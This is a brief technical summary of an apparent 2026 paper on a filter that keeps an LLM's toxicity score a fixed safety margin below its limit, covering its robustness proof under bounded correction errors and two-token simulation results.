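*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter to keep a toxicity score at least a fixed distance ε below its limit. The filter applies a penalty that grows without bound as the score approaches that distance. The disturbance is an error of at most δ in the filter's correction to the first word fragment, so it is matched. If the designer tightens the filter's condition to allow for δ, the guaranteed distance stays the same. Otherwise, it shrinks gradually as δ grows, up to a limit.

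The proof treats the layers of the language model as continuous time and assumes a smooth toxicity score and a correction of unlimited strength that the filter updates at every instant. Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated model with only two word fragments. In 150 runs without disturbances, the median closest approach to the limit was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter. Even so, 1.3% of the runs came closer than the guaranteed minimum distance ε of 0.1, perhaps because the simulation updated the correction in steps.

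The larger margin took 56 times as much control effort. With worst-case errors of up to 0.1, the score passed its limit in 18% of runs with the untightened filter and 55% with the ordinary one. When the errors doubled, the rates were 65% and 78%, so the gap shrank from 37 percentage points to 13.
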